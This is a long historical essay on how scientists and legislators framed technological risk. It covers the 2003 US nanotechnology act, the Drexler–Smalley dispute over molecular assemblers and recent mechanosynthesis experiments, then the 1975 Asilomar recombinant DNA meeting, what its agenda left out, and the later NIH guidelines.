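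The negotiators kept the most alarming passages in the bill. Section 5(c) of the Act put self-replicating nanoscale machines, and their release into nature, first on the list of subjects that might need standards or guidelines. Section 2(b)(10) kept the reference to advanced AI, in plainer words than the House had used. The negotiators also moved the safety study to an earlier date. These choices are hard to explain if the negotiators only wanted to avoid frightening the public.

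Competition for money may fit the pattern better. If the House's study had found molecular manufacturing feasible, the National Academy of Sciences would have had to recommend a research agenda for it, and Drexler's supporters could have used that agenda to claim a share of the programme's funds. A study of guidelines carried no such risk. This is an inference from the text, however, and the negotiators may have thought assemblers impossible, seen no point in paying for a study, and left Sherman's provisions alone as a courtesy to a colleague.

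The change had less effect than either side might have expected. The National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, was still hearing evidence in August 2005, after the deadline, and published its review in 2006. It assessed both self-assembly and the kind of manufacturing that Drexler had proposed, which Congress had removed from the feasibility study. It answered section 5(c) with a chapter on responsible development, which dealt mainly with the effects of existing nanomaterials on health and the environment.

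### How much money was involved

The Act authorised about $3.68 billion for the fiscal years 2005 to 2008. The National Science Foundation could receive up to $1.73 billion of this and the Department of Energy $1.46 billion, with the rest divided among NASA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Environmental Protection Agency. An authorisation sets a limit but does not provide the money. The Act authorised about $890 million for the five agencies for 2006, but they planned to spend about $663 million. The Department of Defense and the National Institutes of Health, for which the Act authorised no money, planned to spend another $374 million.

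The agencies sorted their plans for that year into seven categories, such as nanomaterials, devices and research facilities. None was for molecular manufacturing. The closest in name was "nanomanufacturing", with $47 million of the $1,054 million total.

Annual spending reached $1.9 billion in 2010 and fell to an estimated $1.5 billion in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service. It later recovered to $2.25 billion in 2024 and an estimated $2.12 billion in 2025, according to the National Science and Technology Council. The president requested $1.45 billion for 2026, which would bring the total since 2001 to nearly $47 billion.

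### Did the initiative grow from Drexler's vision?

Drexler argued in 2004 that researchers had used the excitement around his idea to win money for unrelated work, and had then tried to push the idea out of the field. If so, the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) was in effect a programme inspired by his idea and diverted to other work. The British physicist Richard Jones objects that the NNI did not grow from Drexler's vision.

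The initiative's records mostly support Jones. The agencies that planned it were already funding chemistry, physics and materials research, and continued to do so. There was never any assembler funding to divert. The initiative's own account of its history begins with a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman. Officials had an obvious reason to prefer a Nobel laureate to Drexler as a founder, but Joy also credited Feynman with imagining the technology first.

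The promises made in 2000 are also consistent with the technical explanation for rejecting Drexler. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, quotes President Clinton's speech launching the programme, in which he spoke of materials ten times as strong as steel, storing the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube, and detecting tumours only a few cells across. None of these clearly requires an assembler, so a scientist who thought assemblers impossible could have made the same promises without contradicting that view.

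But the programme's language was sometimes much broader than its research. In a fact sheet, the White House promised "the Next Industrial Revolution" and described an "ability to manipulate and move matter". Readers who knew *Engines of Creation* could reasonably have taken this for Drexler's idea. Some scientists also still connected the field with his book. *The future of nanotechnology*, a researcher's article in Physics World, says the book "raised one big spectre", of machines that could copy themselves and wipe out ordinary life.

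Some legislators made the same connection. In its 2003 report the House committee asked for research on the ethical concerns raised by "molecular assembly technologies", so its members presumably thought the programme was about more than sunscreens and stronger plastics. Jones's objection explains why most of the money went to chemistry and materials science, but not why the negotiators replaced the House's question about molecular manufacturing with one that a leading supporter of the bill thought people could already answer.

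## The argument that molecular manufacturing was impossible

The negotiators who removed molecular manufacturing from the 2003 act may simply have believed it was impossible. Richard Smalley, the initiative's best-known scientific advocate, had publicly said so since 2001. If he was right, researchers had refuted the warning about runaway assemblers and did not need to distance themselves from it.

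Smalley made his case in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in *Scientific American* in September 2001. Drexler answered with an open letter in April 2003. On 1 December, two days before the act became law, *Chemical & Engineering News* printed that letter, two replies from Smalley and a second letter from Drexler. The exchange appears with an introduction in Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Smalley had not always been an opponent. He wrote that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had got him started in nanotechnology.

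### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The strength and direction of a chemical bond depend on all the atoms nearby. Smalley argued that a machine inserting one atom would therefore have to control the surrounding atoms as well, in passages that Finney (2001) copied to an email list in *Re: SciAm*. If the machine used an arm for each atom, the arms would be too thick to fit into the space of about a nanometre, because they too are made of atoms. Smalley called this the fat fingers problem. The arms would also bond to the atom they were carrying and often fail to release it in the right place, which was the sticky fingers problem.

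Smalley had already used both arguments in a 1997 interview with the *Los Angeles Times*. In *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, Pescovitz quotes Smalley's estimate that 10 or 20 atoms matter in a typical reaction. Each can move in three directions, so a machine might have to control 60 separate motions.

Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. He said assemblers would position whole molecules and, "like enzymes and ribosomes", would not need to grip individual atoms.

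The answer to the fat fingers argument is that chemists make complicated molecules in flasks without gripping any of the atoms, because the bonds inside each molecule already hold its atoms in place. The ribosome, also without gripping individual atoms, joins molecules in an order set by genetic instructions.

The "sticky fingers" problem is a more serious constraint, since a tool must hold its load firmly and then let go. Whether it lets go depends on which bond breaks first, so the problem could prevent one tool from working but not another. Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?*, a defence of Drexler, describes a tool that would attach a carbon atom to a diamond surface, twist through 90 degrees to break one of its own bonds to the atom, and pull away to break the other. In 2003 this had been calculated but not shown by experiment.

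Drexler called Smalley's argument about fingers a straw man, which was only partly fair. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) quotes Drexler's promise in his popular book, *Engines of Creation*, that the machines would bond atoms "in virtually any stable pattern, adding a few at a time". He later described building "atom by atom" as an inaccurate popularisation. Drexler was defending his technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), against criticism that Smalley had aimed at the popular one.

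Smalley had also seen a way round his own objection. In the 1997 interview he said that a bare finger could not build with atoms, but added that with a catalyst or enzyme at its tip, "I think you can do it". Four years later he wrote that the robots would never arrive. Bill Joy's essay appeared in between, so public alarm may have hardened Smalley's position. But he already doubted in 1997 that universal assemblers would bring abundance, and he returned to enzymes in 2003, so his tone may have changed more than his view of the chemistry.

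### Enzymes and water

In his first reply, Smalley accepted that a machine with something like an enzyme or ribosome could do precise chemistry, but he asked where the enzymes would come from and how the machine would detect and replace a damaged one. He also argued that enzymes work only in water and so cannot make anything unstable in water. Living things, he wrote, do not make silicon crystals, steel, copper or titanium. He concluded that a wet assembler could never build a laser or a computer memory, and that a dry one would need a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries".

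Smalley's claim that enzymes need water to work was wrong as he stated it. The Foresight Institute cites a 1984 paper in *Science* by Zaks and Klibanov, which showed that many enzymes work in organic solvents without water. Some even act on vapours. But an enzyme that works in a solvent cannot make steel, so his point that enzymes can make only a limited range of products still holds.

In his second letter, Drexler described a factory with no enzymes or living cells rather than defending wet assemblers. Conveyors would carry molecules to machines that press them together. He argued that keeping the molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley complained that Drexler had "walked out of the room" in which they were discussing real chemistry.

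Smalley had some reason to complain. The ribosome shows that a molecular machine can follow instructions to build something, but it works in water and makes only chains of amino acids. Drexler could cite it to show that such a machine didn't need fingers, but not as evidence that a dry factory could build in diamond or metal.

Smalley made his best argument in his last letter. When a robot arm pushes two molecules together they will react, he wrote, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". Drexler had said that an engineer who got the wrong product could change the conditions or choose another product. Smalley doubted that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. Drexler had calculations for a few reactions, but neither man had experiments that could show how long the list was. Smalley then overreached by treating Drexler's lack of a working strategy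 as an admission that the idea could not work.

Smalley and Drexler were often answering different questions. Smalley asked which reactions a chemist could carry out, while Drexler argued that physical law allowed a certain kind of factory. Otávio Bueno, in the title of a paper listed by Techné (2004), asked whether this was a case of incommensurability, in which two sides have no common standard for comparing their claims. Smalley and Drexler had a common standard at least for claims about particular reactions, because an experiment could show whether a given reaction worked.

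### From chemistry to public fear

Drexler was the first to bring up motives, suggesting in his open letter that Smalley feared for research funding. He quoted Smalley as saying that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from nanotechnology. Baum's introduction also reported that Smalley thought speculation about dangers threatened public support.

Smalley ended the exchange by describing a talk he had recently given to about 700 pupils in the Houston area. He had read 30 of the essays they wrote for the occasion. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most showed deep worry about the future. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. He asked other chemists to help him show children that there would be "no such monster".

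The essays had no bearing on whether the machines could work. They also do not show that Smalley was protecting grants, since anyone who sincerely thought the machines impossible would want to calm frightened children. But the wish to reassure them may have affected how much he claimed. His argument about the short list supported serious doubt, but a child who fears the end of the world would find "never" much more comforting than "probably not".

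Drexler also used the public debate to ask for an independent review and a coordinated engineering programme. He warned that failing to develop molecular manufacturing would amount to "unilateral disarmament".

The magazine made the disagreement look simpler than it was by asking whether assemblers were "physically possible", which invited a yes or a no. It did not start the quarrel, since Drexler had already published his open letter. Kaplan and Radin nevertheless hold the media partly responsible for the two opposed camps. They call such publications "para-scientific", meaning they have close ties to scientific journals but also address readers with other kinds of expertise. In their account, Drexler and Smalley also used the magazine to draw the boundaries of nanotechnology, and the controversy attracted readers and influenced policy and research agendas.

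Richard Jones gave a more qualified answer in Physics World in August 2004. He did not think Drexler's rigid machines fundamentally contradicted any physical law, but he expected practical problems. Brownian motion, the constant jostling of molecules, would shake the parts, and surfaces at that scale tend to stick together. He thought Drexler's approach was the least likely to succeed, and preferred to imitate the soft machinery of living cells.

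The exchange still influenced official reviews. Britain's Royal Society reported in 2004 that it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. According to Open Philanthropy, the only sources the report cited on the subject were the Drexler–Smalley letters, a paper Drexler had co-written, and the opinion of a Harvard chemist.

### Factories without free-living replicators

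Drexler changed his account of the danger in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix. They argued that doing without self-copying machines would be simpler and more efficient. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) compared the result to a desktop printer, a bulky machine that has a fan and rubber feet and cannot go anywhere.

Such factories could still multiply quickly if people used each one to build another. *Nanosystems* had proposed production systems that could double in less than 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. At that rate one factory could become a billion in three and a half days, but only if people supplied the materials, power and instructions.

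In the revised account, "gray goo" was an unlikely accident. Drexler still held that runaway replicators were physically possible, but he saw no incentive for anyone to do the difficult engineering they would require. He now saw the chief danger in deliberate uses of the technology, such as making new weapons quickly and cheaply. Smalley's promise that there would be no mechanical monster did not address that danger.

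Drexler accepted some responsibility for the confusion. He wrote that researchers had begun dropping small self-replicating systems from their designs more than a decade earlier, and that he should have started describing desktop factories sooner. He also regretted the catchy name "grey goo". He too had a reason to calm the public, because he wanted support for research on molecular manufacturing.

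### The National Research Council's verdict

Congress had asked the National Research Council whether self-assembly could be used to manufacture materials and devices. The council easily answered yes, since manufacturers already used it to make materials such as semi-permeable membranes and simple devices such as medical sensors. It was harder to determine whether any process could build complex systems with molecular precision.

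Self-assembly alone is unlikely to do so, because nothing corrects its mistakes. The parts meet through random thermal motion and sometimes join wrongly. Cooling them reduces the errors but soon makes assembly too slow. Suppose that each part has a probability *e* of going in wrongly, that the errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the product. The share of good products with *n* parts is then:

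(1 − *e*)^*n*

| Error rate per part | 1,000 parts | 1 million parts | 10 million parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | Effectively none | Effectively none |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in a billion | Almost 100% | 99.9% | 99% |

If assembly averages one error per million parts, more than a third of products with one million parts will be free of errors, compared with about one in 22,000 products with ten million parts.

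Factories and living cells avoid this by checking their work in stages. Suppose a manufacturer builds the ten-million-part product from 10,000 modules of 1,000 parts each. About one module in a thousand will be faulty. If a perfect test removes the faulty ones, and joining each module carries the same one-in-a-million chance of error, about 99% of finished products will work. The formula is therefore a much stronger objection to unaided self-assembly than to a factory that can test its parts. In his second letter, Drexler relied on such methods, including spare components that take over when others fail.

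The Council judged that Drexler's calculations used accepted science but described machines that nobody could yet build. Showing that a structure would be stable, it noted, does not explain how to make it. The Council could not predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency that such machines might achieve. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of rockets, which later reached space, and to modern studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

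Open Philanthropy later noted that the Council identified no specific technical flaw in the calculations. The Council also did not endorse Smalley's "never". It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory, and it wanted small proof-of-principle studies that would be useful in themselves. It did not name particular reactions to try.

### What laboratories can build now

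Some of those demonstrations now exist. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a surface. Researchers at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, instead stand specially made molecules on a silicon surface and move a flat silicon chip above them, so that each molecule serves as both the tip and the tool.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used molecules that each carried a pair of carbon atoms. They switched off the voltage, moved the chip toward a molecule in tiny steps until the carbon bonded to a chosen site, and pulled the chip back. The carbon detached from the molecule and stayed on the chip. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts (93%). They also arranged 18 carbon atoms in an X and extended some pairs into chains of four.

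These experiments counter the sticky fingers argument. They also contradict Smalley's claim that precise chemistry would need a liquid, since they were done in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, close to absolute zero. The Council had good reason to ask for experiments, because calculations had predicted that the two competing bonds would be almost equally strong, and theory alone could not have shown how reliably the tool would let go.

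Smalley's doubts about unwanted reactions had more support. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same tool on bare silicon. It deposited carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts (54%), and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. But Drexler was also right to answer that an engineer could change the conditions. Cowie and colleagues had covered the surface with hydrogen and exposed only the target sites. Blue and colleagues redesigned the tool, replacing its one germanium atom with carbon and shortening its legs, and the new version removed silicon in all 163 attempts.

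The list of working reactions is still very short. According to a biography of one of the company's scientists in an announcement for *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, the company has added pairs of carbon atoms and removed hydrogen, carbon and silicon. The biography presents this as resolving a question of feasibility, which is fair for single reactions but not for a factory. Cowie and colleagues built one pattern of eight carbon atoms in four steps, with success rates between 84% and 97%. If the steps are independent, about 70% of attempts would complete all four without an error. At 93% a step, only about one attempt in 1,400 would complete a hundred steps without an error. Each tool also delivers its carbon only once, and the chip then has to move to a fresh tool. The company has filed patents and hopes to sell the technology, and the data behind the study by Blue and colleagues are not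 public.

The experiments do not refute Jones's objection, because they were done in extreme cold, which suppresses most of the thermal shaking he expected to cause trouble. The redesigned tool also worked at 77 kelvin, but that is still about 200 degrees Celsius below freezing.

Other laboratories have made progress with softer materials. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) lists artificial molecular machines, programmed structures of folded DNA and proteins designed with AI, but still calls the nanofactory a long-term goal. According to *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026), chemists reported in November 2025 that a molecular motor had directed the synthesis of a rotaxane, a molecule in which a ring is threaded on an axle. In 2015 Drexler told Open Philanthropy that he expected soft machines like these to lead to hard, dry factories. Jones doubted that anyone could make that transition, and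 nobody yet has.

### Other routes to the same danger

Smalley's argument about fingers ruled out one imagined machine, but to dismiss the hazard he needed an argument that covered every machine able to cause it. He attempted one by dividing assemblers into wet and dry kinds, but he did not rule out either. He objected that a wet assembler could not make a radio or a laser, but a replicator does not need either to do damage, and bacteria copy themselves in water without them. His main evidence against a dry assembler was that chemists did not know how to make one work, and they have since learned a little of the chemistry.

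Jones had a better argument against "gray goo", one that does not depend on the details of the machine. Any free-living replicator would have to compete with organisms that have been adapting to the Earth for billions of years. Jones thought it unrealistic for engineers to outdo them within 20 years, and said he would be very surprised if they ever could. This is a judgement about how well evolution works, not a proof. It does not apply to weapons made in a factory under human control, which would not have to compete with living things.

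## How the 1975 Asilomar meeting limited its agenda

Chemists could treat Drexler's warning as an outsider's, but the warning about recombinant DNA came from leading molecular biologists, who paused their own experiments and asked everyone else to do the same. They then organised the meeting that decided which dangers the field would deal with. They chose laboratory accidents and left out biological weapons and human genetic engineering.

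### From one experiment to an international pause

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to use SV40, a monkey virus, to carry genes into animal cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz wanted to put SV40's own genes into *E. coli*, so that the bacteria would copy them. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and nobody knew whether it could cause cancer in people, many of whom had received it by accident in polio vaccine.

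Mertz described the plan that June during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991) quotes Pollack's complaint that *E. coli* was "a bug that grows in your gut". Fredrickson was not a detached historian, since he directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981 and was responsible for its rules on this research.

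Mertz had a different worry, about whether scientists should develop genetic engineering at all. As a student she had taken a class on the social consequences of manipulating genes. She gave up the project, and *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes her later view that it was "for society to decide" whether a discovery was to its benefit.

Berg at first dismissed Pollack's objection, but after talking to colleagues he put off the step that involved *E. coli*. That summer he also heard wider concerns discussed at a summer school in Sicily. Cobb repeats a journalist's account of an evening there when about eighty people drank beer and argued until midnight about human engineering and the control of behaviour. Berg would have preferred to talk about health hazards, but "couldn't get a word in edgewise".

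By 1973 an enzyme called EcoRI had made it much easier to join DNA, because it leaves loose ends that stick to any other DNA cut in the same way. In June, at a Gordon Conference, an informal research meeting in New England, Herbert Boyer reported that he and Stanley Cohen had used EcoRI to join two plasmids. Plasmids are small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, and each of these two carried resistance to a different antibiotic. Two researchers from Cambridge in England asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards. The next morning, after about half an hour of discussion, the participants who had not yet left voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee. In the letter that followed, which *Science* printed in September, Singer and Söll warned that some of the new molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public.

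The Academy asked Berg to take charge, and he gathered six other scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, researchers had been requesting plasmids for the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, and he was "really shocked". In a letter published that July, the group asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One was giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other viral DNA.

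Cohen and Boyer also signed the letter, though they had not attended the April meeting. According to Fredrickson, Cohen feared that a committee without plasmid specialists would single out his research, and he threatened to write his own letter. Researchers were already paying attention to how the choice of which dangers to address would affect their own work.

### Who attended

Berg asked for suggestions about whom to invite to Asilomar, but Fredrickson states that the final list was Berg's. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. The organizers had looked for people who were doing or planning recombinant DNA research, or who could help to assess its hazards. The reporters had to agree not to publish anything until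 the meeting ended.

Matthew Meselson of Harvard was not at Asilomar. He was an expert on bacterial genetics who had campaigned against biological weapons and helped bring about President Nixon's 1969 decision to abandon the American programme. Cobb found nothing in Berg's or Meselson's papers to suggest that Berg had considered inviting him. Ethan Signer, the MIT biologist who had taught Mertz's class, came closer to being invited. One of the session organisers asked him about the risks of mixing animal and bacterial DNA. Signer proposed to talk about eugenics and who should control the direction of research, and was not invited.

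The meeting was also short of people who knew about epidemics. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with outbreaks of intestinal disease, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics. The panel members admitted that they probably had too little experience. Anderson later described the participants as "a bunch of innocents abroad".

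### Weapons, human genetics and the public

On the first morning, 24 February, David Baltimore ruled out discussion of biological weapons, which he said the meeting was "not designed to deal with". He also ruled out the genetic engineering of human beings, arguing that its ethical and political questions could obscure the technical discussion of hazards.

Scientists themselves had made human genetic engineering a public issue. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* recounts that the geneticist Hermann Muller proposed in the late 1950s that society should clone outstanding people, and later campaigned for a sperm bank stocked by Nobel laureates. Joshua Lederberg, another scientist known for such predictions, was in the audience at Asilomar. By the late 1970s, molecular biologists were criticising these ideas as speculative when members of the public repeated them.

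The exclusion was easier to defend in 1975 than that history suggests. Laboratories were ready to put new DNA into bacteria within weeks, but nobody could make planned changes to a person's genes. Mertz had reasoned similarly when she started her project, telling herself that *E. coli* was "still a long way" from people.

The organisers included "ethical and legal concerns" among the meeting's five subjects and gave the third evening to a panel of lawyers. The lawyers talked mainly about who would make the rules and who would pay for an accident. Daniel Singer, Maxine Singer's husband, told the scientists that the public paid for their research and must have a say in it. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University explained negligence and liability, and suggested that the US secretary of labor might end up with the final authority over the scientists' laboratories.

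That morning participants had received a letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. In this *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA*, Ausubel, Beckwith and colleagues argued that decisions about the research "must not be made without public participation". They did not believe that molecular biologists could regulate the research wisely on their own, and they wanted the pause to continue until the public had a larger role. The meeting never formally discussed the letter. Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, later said that most people had read it and thrown it away.

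The signers were qualified molecular biologists and bacterial geneticists, and Jonathan Beckwith's team had been the first to isolate a gene, in 1969. They were partly responsible for their absence from the meeting. Berg seems to have invited Beckwith, who did not come, and another signer, Jonathan King, said it would have been "a set-up" to have "one left guy" among so many.

### Matching containment to risk

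Participants examined the remaining subject, laboratory hazards, in detail. They adopted the rule that the effectiveness of containment "should match, as closely as possible, the estimated risk", in the words of the conference's summary statement. They set out four increasingly strict levels of precaution.

| Level | Expected danger | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Small and well understood | Laboratory coats, no food or smoking, prompt disinfection |
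| Low | A new organism, but unlikely to be more harmful or to live in new places | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted entry, safety cabinets for work that creates sprays |
| Moderate | A real chance of disease or ecological damage | Gloves, more use of cabinets, air pressure kept low so that air flows inward |
| High | Possibly severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of all air and waste |

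These barriers are physical. Brenner led a session on biological containment, which meant using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The two methods reinforce each other. For example, if one organism in a thousand gets past the physical barriers, and one in a million of the weakened organisms can survive outside, then only one in a billion will do both, provided the two chances are independent. The idea caught on quickly, and one group worked late into the night to design a safer virus for carrying DNA.

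Under this rule, for example, Berg's abandoned SV40 experiment could not take place at the minimal level, which was for bacteria and plasmids that already exchange genes in nature. To put the whole virus into *E. coli*, a researcher would need a moderate-level laboratory and a weakened strain. No such strain was ready, so the experiment would have to wait. If the researcher instead purified one piece of the virus and showed that it did not make cells grow like tumour cells, ordinary strains would be acceptable at the moderate level, and the work could move to the low level once weakened strains were available. For the time being, researchers could not use DNA from highly dangerous microbes or DNA containing toxin genes at any level, or grow more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

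The rule let most research restart and let scientists change the precautions as they learned more, as NIH did when it later relaxed them. Its weakness was that the risk estimates were largely guesses. The participants acknowledged that their ignorance made the risks hard to estimate, and Fredrickson writes that one working group assigned its containment levels "arbitrarily".

Scientists who disagreed about the size of a laboratory risk could change the meeting's outcome. The working group on animal viruses first proposed that most experiments go ahead under existing safety guidelines. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, was the only member to insist on waiting for safer strains. A day later the group endorsed biological as well as physical containment, and the final statement required weakened strains for whole viruses. Signer and Science for the People had no similar chance to influence the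 outcome, because they disagreed about which questions should be discussed at the meeting.

The containment rule could not have covered the excluded subjects anyway. Containment prevents accidental releases, but a government that builds a biological weapon intends to release it. A safer laboratory also would not settle whether anyone should alter human genes.

### The missing ban on military research

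The Plasmid Working Group had tried to put weapons on the agenda. In its report, *Proposed Guidelines on Potential Biohazards Associated with Experiments Involving Genetically Altered Microorganisms*, Cohen, Novick and colleagues concluded that military uses were "perhaps the greatest potential" source of hazard from altered microbes, and asked for an international treaty banning the production of such microbes for military purposes.

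The organisers spent the last night writing a statement for the whole meeting and left this request out. They handed out copies on the morning of 27 February, with the meeting due to end at noon.

The historian Susan Wright used the tapes of that session for a critical account, which Cobb reports. Some participants tried repeatedly to add that certain experiments were too dangerous to do under any circumstances, and Berg and Baltimore firmly opposed them. When someone asked why the passage on weapons was missing, Baltimore answered that this was "a conscious decision". He said that opinion had split over whether the question was practical or philosophical, and that several people had told the organisers it concerned "rights of free inquiry". If Wright is correct, the organisers deliberately excluded weapons rather than simply running out of time to discuss them.

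Berg then offered a substitute statement that "there is a class of experiments that should not be done at all", regardless of the containment "available today". Only a few participants opposed it. The statement did not mention weapons, and the word "today" left open whether the same experiments could be done later with better containment.

Two proposals may have been confused in this exchange. The working group wanted to ban military work and also to forbid its most dangerous class of experiments, such as giving *E. coli* the genes for botulinum toxin. Baltimore's remark about free inquiry and Berg's substitute both fit the second proposal better. The objectors may therefore have won much of what they argued for, since the final statement deferred experiments with toxin genes, while the military ban disappeared with little debate.

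Shortly before lunch, Berg called for a show of hands on the whole statement. Four or five people voted against it, including Lederberg, James Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. Anderson later explained that he voted in favour because he "hadn't had time to consider all the issues" and so could not reject it outright.

### Why the organisers kept to laboratory hazards

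In May 1975, Baltimore wrote to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that the organisers had not discussed weapons because they were "more concerned about the potential public health consequences of current research". That is believable, since many of the people at the meeting were about to do that research. But he did not tell the agency that a working group had asked for a ban, or that the organisers had chosen to omit it.

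The organisers might also have thought, as the working group did, that weapons were a matter for treaties. In Gieryn's terms this would be protection of autonomy, because it makes governments and armies responsible for the danger. But the organisers do not seem to have known whether any treaty applied. According to Cobb, Baltimore remarked at a meeting after Asilomar that a treaty on biological warfare would be a good idea, and an official from the arms control agency then telephoned to tell him that the 1972 convention covered new weapons. The organisers had therefore set the subject aside before they knew whether anyone else was dealing with it, when the Soviet Union was already working on such weapons.

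The need for agreement is the best-supported explanation for the limited agenda. The meeting lasted three and a half days, and Baltimore warned on the first morning that if the participants could not agree, they had nobody else to turn to. His explanation on the last day, that opinion had split, fits this account. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky listed ways to bring in more views, such as asking health organisations for nominations, but conceded that the organisers might then have lost control of the issues. Berg had also shown a preference for focusing on health hazards as early as 1971, in Sicily.

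Still, the participants could agree on laboratory rules and also mention other risks. In their summary statement, they warned that large-scale use of the technique in industry, medicine and agriculture might eventually cause serious problems. They could have added a similar sentence about weapons without agreeing on what to do about them.

Fear of legislation probably affected how the meeting ended more than what was on its agenda. On the second day, Lederberg said he worried that strict recommendations might end up "crystallizing into legislation". Fredrickson writes that after the lawyers' evening panel, the scientists resolved to unite and show that they could finish what they had begun. This helps explain why so many of them accepted a hurriedly written statement on the last morning, though Lederberg voted against it. It explains the exclusions from the agenda less well, because Baltimore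 had announced them two days before the panel.

The outcome of the 1975 meeting does not look like a simple attempt to protect research money. At the 1973 Asilomar meeting on tumour viruses, scientists had worried that safety precautions would use up their grants. In 1975 they accepted expensive precautions anyway, and many went home to ask their universities for more secure laboratories.

Some participants also had a financial interest that the meeting never openly discussed. Stanford University applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's methods in November 1974, about four months after both men had signed the letter asking for a pause. Berg knew about the application. His graduate student John Morrow, who had worked with Cohen and Boyer, wrote to him on 23 January 1975 to protest that the application did not name Morrow as an inventor. In a memo of 10 February, Stanford's licensing manager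 described talks with the university's biochemists about how it would look to seek a patent while telling other scientists to "go slow". They considered dropping the application or giving it to an outside body, but Stanford went ahead with it.

Berg had reservations about patenting academic work, and he also feared that publicity about the patent application might derail the discussion of safety. Few participants knew about the application, but Robert Helling did. He was a co-author of Cohen and Boyer's and had refused to give up his claim as an inventor. When he asked Cohen about the application at Asilomar, Cohen would not discuss it.

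Because of this secrecy, the participants lacked information they could have used to judge one another's advice. There is little sign that the patent caused the exclusions. Stanford's lawyer said neither inventor would profit personally, and Cohen told the patent attorney the same about himself. Cohen also helped write the report that called for a ban on military work, and he voted against the organisers' statement.

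## How the rules on recombinant DNA were relaxed

The day after the Asilomar meeting ended, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the meeting's statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The committee then spent about a year drafting fuller guidelines, which NIH released on 23 June 1976. By about 1982 NIH had lifted most of the restrictions, and some of the scientists who had first asked for caution had campaigned to end them.

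The guidelines turned Asilomar's four levels of precaution into four classes of laboratory, from P1, with ordinary benches, to P4, with air locks and treated waste. They also graded the bacteria, starting with EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which came from a hospital patient in the 1920s. EK2 was a version weakened so that no more than one cell in 100 million should preserve the new DNA outside the laboratory. Each experiment required a minimum combination of laboratory and strain. To put random pieces of mouse DNA into bacteria, for example, a researcher needed a P3 laboratory and an EK2 strain.

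The guidelines had no clear procedure for changing them. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, argues in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that this omission may have caused more trouble than the strictness of the guidelines, because any proposal to loosen a rule could look like a violation of it.

### The Cambridge hearings

On the day NIH released the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened hearings on a P3 laboratory that Harvard wanted to build. Some Harvard biologists opposed it, including Ruth Hubbard and her husband, the Nobel laureate George Wald. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had fought the university for years.

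*Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) argues that the hearings turned a question of research policy into one of public health. Vellucci asked whether recombinant DNA research belonged in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. When a Harvard biochemist assured him that it was safe, Vellucci recalled waking up as a boy to find millions of dead fish in the Charles River. Massachusetts cities had broad powers to stop anything that might injure public health, so the council could act without waiting for the federal government. It halted the work for three months and appointed a review board of residents.

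The board included a nun, an engineer and a community activist, and it heard more than 100 hours of testimony. In January 1977 it recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines, with some extra precautions. Its members wrote that the universities' possible loss of "valuable funds" or of researchers "was never an issue in the deliberations". People with no grants at stake had reached much the same conclusion as NIH, which is some evidence that the guidelines did more than protect scientists' interests. But the board, like Asilomar's organisers, treated the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering as outside its task.

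The city's ordinance banned P4 work and made the NIH guidelines compulsory. David Baltimore, who had helped run the Asilomar meeting, complained to the provost of MIT that the ordinance forbade research NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. The city's health commissioner was unmoved, and thought that if biologists lacked organisms safe enough for their experiments, they had a reason to create some.

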